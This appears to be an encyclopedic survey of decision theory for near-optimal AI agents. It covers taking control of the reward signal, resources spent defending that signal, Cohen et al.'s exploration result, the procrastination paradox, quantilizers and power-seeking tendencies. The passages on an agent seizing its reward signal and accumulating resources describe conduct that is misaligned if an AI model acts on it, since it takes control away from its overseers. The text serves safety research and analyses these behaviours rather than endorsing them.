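This argument concerns agents that plan very well and is not a theorem about exactly optimal ones, so it has no formal existence premise or stated ε. According to Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, one of the argument's assumptions is that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal one at any winnable game.

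How close to optimal the agent must be depends on how much it can gain by controlling the signal. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.9 per step and controlling the signal earns 1, with γ = 0.99. If the agent can take control but never does, this lowers its value by 0.1 on the scaled measure. A deterministic agent that is 0.01-optimal after every history must therefore take control within about ten steps of first being able to. If the agent only has to be 0.01-optimal from the start, and its first opportunity comes after step 459, it never has to take control.

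The tolerance also affects how many resources the agent uses. Suppose the agent cares only about keeping the signal, and using n units of energy to defend it leaves a 1/n probability of losing it. With an unlimited supply of energy, no amount is optimal. With a limited supply, an optimal agent uses all of it, while a 0.01-optimal agent can stop at 100 units.

Wyeth and Hutter cite this argument as a reason to look beyond reward-maximising agents to agents with other utility functions, which designers could specify. Discounted rewards guarantee an optimal policy under the usual conditions, but a utility function chosen for safety may be discontinuous and have no optimal policy.

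### Agents that must try everything

In their paper on the dangers of curiosity, Cohen and colleagues study agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, meaning that the gap between the agent's value and the optimal value tends to zero. They prove that, for such an agent, every event almost surely either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if the agent no longer has recurring, recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. The agent's own destruction is one of these events, so the agent almost surely is either destroyed or loses such opportunities to destroy itself. They call an agent in the second case incapacitated because it has lost so much control.

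The theorem assumes that the agent's value in its real environment does not approach the maximum. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose the agent encounters some situation infinitely often but tries a certain plan there only n times.
2. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the real one until the agent tries the plan once more, and then gives the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent's history is the same in both environments, so in the second it repeatedly passes up a value of 1. Its own value stays below 1 by some margin, so it is not asymptotically optimal, which is a contradiction.
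4. The agent therefore tries every computable plan infinitely often in such situations. If one of these plans has at least a fixed probability of destroying it each time, it is eventually destroyed.

The theorem assumes that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent exists. Cohen and colleagues constructed one, Inq, for bounded horizons in 2019. Whether one exists for unbounded horizons is an open question, so the theorem might not apply to any agent in that case.

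Unlike the self-modification theorem, this result also holds for approximately optimal agents. If the agent's gap only has to fall below ε eventually, the same proof works as long as the agent's value in the real environment eventually stays below 1 − ε by a fixed margin.

The conclusion depends on requiring success in *every* environment. A Bayes-optimal agent such as AIXI may stop exploring. In an example from the same paper, one action always earns 1/2. The other earns 0 forever with prior probability 1/2, and otherwise earns 0 before some unknown step and 1 afterwards. With γ = 0.9, testing the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But after a failed test at step 100, testing again has an expected value of at most 0.455, so the agent does better to stick with the first action.

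### The procrastination paradox

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky described a chain of agents that fails even though an optimal policy exists. The goal is for some agent to press a button at any time, so pressing at once is optimal. Each agent follows the rule "wait if you can prove that a later agent will press, and otherwise press". All the agents use the same formal system for proofs and trust whatever it proves. The first agent reasons as follows:

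1. The second agent will either press or wait.
2. If it waits, it has proved that a later agent will press.
3. Whatever it has proved is true.
4. So the second agent or a later one will press.

The first agent therefore waits. Every later agent can construct the same proof, so none of them presses the button, and the conclusion they all proved is false.

The mistake is in step 3. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if the system proves it. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares discussed the paradox in 2014 as a problem for self-improving agents. An agent that trusts its successors completely can prove falsehoods, but one that trusts them too little may be unable to approve even a harmless successor.

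As with the button that pays more later, each wait preserves the optimal value, but waiting forever earns 0.

Discounting prevents endless waiting because the value that successors must deliver keeps growing. Suppose the first agent waits only if it expects a future worth at least 0.5, out of a maximum of 1. With γ = 0.9, if no agent presses, the next agent's future must be worth at least 0.5/0.9, the one after that 0.5/0.9², and so on. The seventh successor's future would have to be worth about 1.05, which is impossible. So if the first agent's expectation is correct, some agent must press before then.

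A fixed deadline also works, because the last agent has no successor to rely on. A deadline that moves forward with every step fails, as the agent with a two-step horizon showed. Discounting and a fixed deadline both remove the infinite chain in which every agent can pass the task on, but neither makes it valid for a system to assert its own soundness.

### Guarantees that do not need an optimum

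In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers, which choose a good action at random instead of looking for the best one. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as the distribution of actions a person might take. It ranks the actions by expected utility and draws one from the top fraction q of the distribution.

Quantilization works even when no action is best. In the undiscounted button example, suppose the base policy tosses a fair coin at each step and presses at the first heads. This policy is worth about 0.31. A quantilizer that draws from the best 10% of its pressing times is worth about 0.80, and drawing from the best 1% raises that to about 0.88. A smaller fraction q is always better here, so there is no best q. Similarly, in Satan's apple, there is no best tolerance for someone who settles for nearly the best number of slices.

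The safety guarantee holds because a quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If a plan drawn from the base distribution causes a disaster with probability one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one with probability at most one in 10,000. This bound applies to a single draw of a whole plan. If the agent draws a new action at every step, the factors can multiply, so with q = 1/2 a disaster could become about a million times as likely after 20 steps.

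The base distribution also has to be safe. Turner and Tadepalli show that quantilizers with a uniform base distribution over finitely many outcomes tend towards larger sets of outcomes just as optimal agents do, so choosing less aggressively is not enough to remove the tendency. Cohen and colleagues have concerns about quantilization as a proposed solution to reward intervention.

Another approach compares the agent with a person rather than with an optimal policy. Cohen and colleagues propose Mentee, an agent that lets a mentor choose its exploratory actions, as a safer alternative to asymptotically optimal agents. If Mentee's horizon is bounded and its prior includes the mentor's true policy, it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor tends to zero. The mentor does not have to be an expert but must explore safely. When it is not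 exploring, Mentee maximises expected reward under its own beliefs, so its definition still involves an optimum, though its guarantee does not.

Regret bounds do not require the agent to follow an optimal policy, but they limit its total loss rather than any single mistake. If each complete failure adds 1 to regret, an agent with a regret of 1,000 over a million episodes could have failed completely in 1,000 of them.

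### Are optimal agents a useful limiting case?

Critics object that trained systems are not optimal and may not pursue the reward they were trained on. Alexander Turner, lead author on both power-seeking papers, made the second objection himself in 2022. He argued that reward changes a network during training but does not ensure that the network will try to maximise reward in new situations. Turner and Tadepalli cite this argument.

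An example from Turner and colleagues illustrates the first objection. An agent can go left or right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, almost all of an astronomically large number of actions lead to the same final state, but one action leads to a second state and another to a third. An optimal agent has more options on the right. An agent that learns by trying random actions will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so in practice it has more options on the left.

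In defense of assuming optimality, Everitt and colleagues suggest that perfect rationality is a limit that increasingly intelligent agents approach, and Turner and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning is meant to bring learned policies closer to optimality. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the learning algorithm DQN could not find its way out of the first room, so changing the rewards could not make it seek outcomes elsewhere. Turner and Tadepalli argue that Go-Explore, which explores far better, probably would tend to leave the room. They speculate that more capable algorithms will generally behave more as the theory predicts.

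The theorem about optimal agents is informative about nearly optimal ones only if they behave similarly. For self-modification, they do at any fixed step t, since the possible loss ε/γᵗ⁻¹ tends to zero as ε does. But for any fixed ε above zero, the agent may eventually lose everything. The theorem is therefore a reasonable guide to what a very good agent does soon, but not to what it does in the long run.

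Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that, under mild conditions, if a sequence of decision procedures converges to one with a power-seeking tendency, the procedures in the sequence also have that tendency from some point on. For a finite set of reorderings, this follows if the limiting procedure strictly favours one set of outcomes under each reordering. Ties are a problem because Turner and Tadepalli's definition of a tendency ignores them. A limiting procedure that is always indifferent between two sets satisfies the definition, even though every procedure in the sequence might slightly favour the smaller set.
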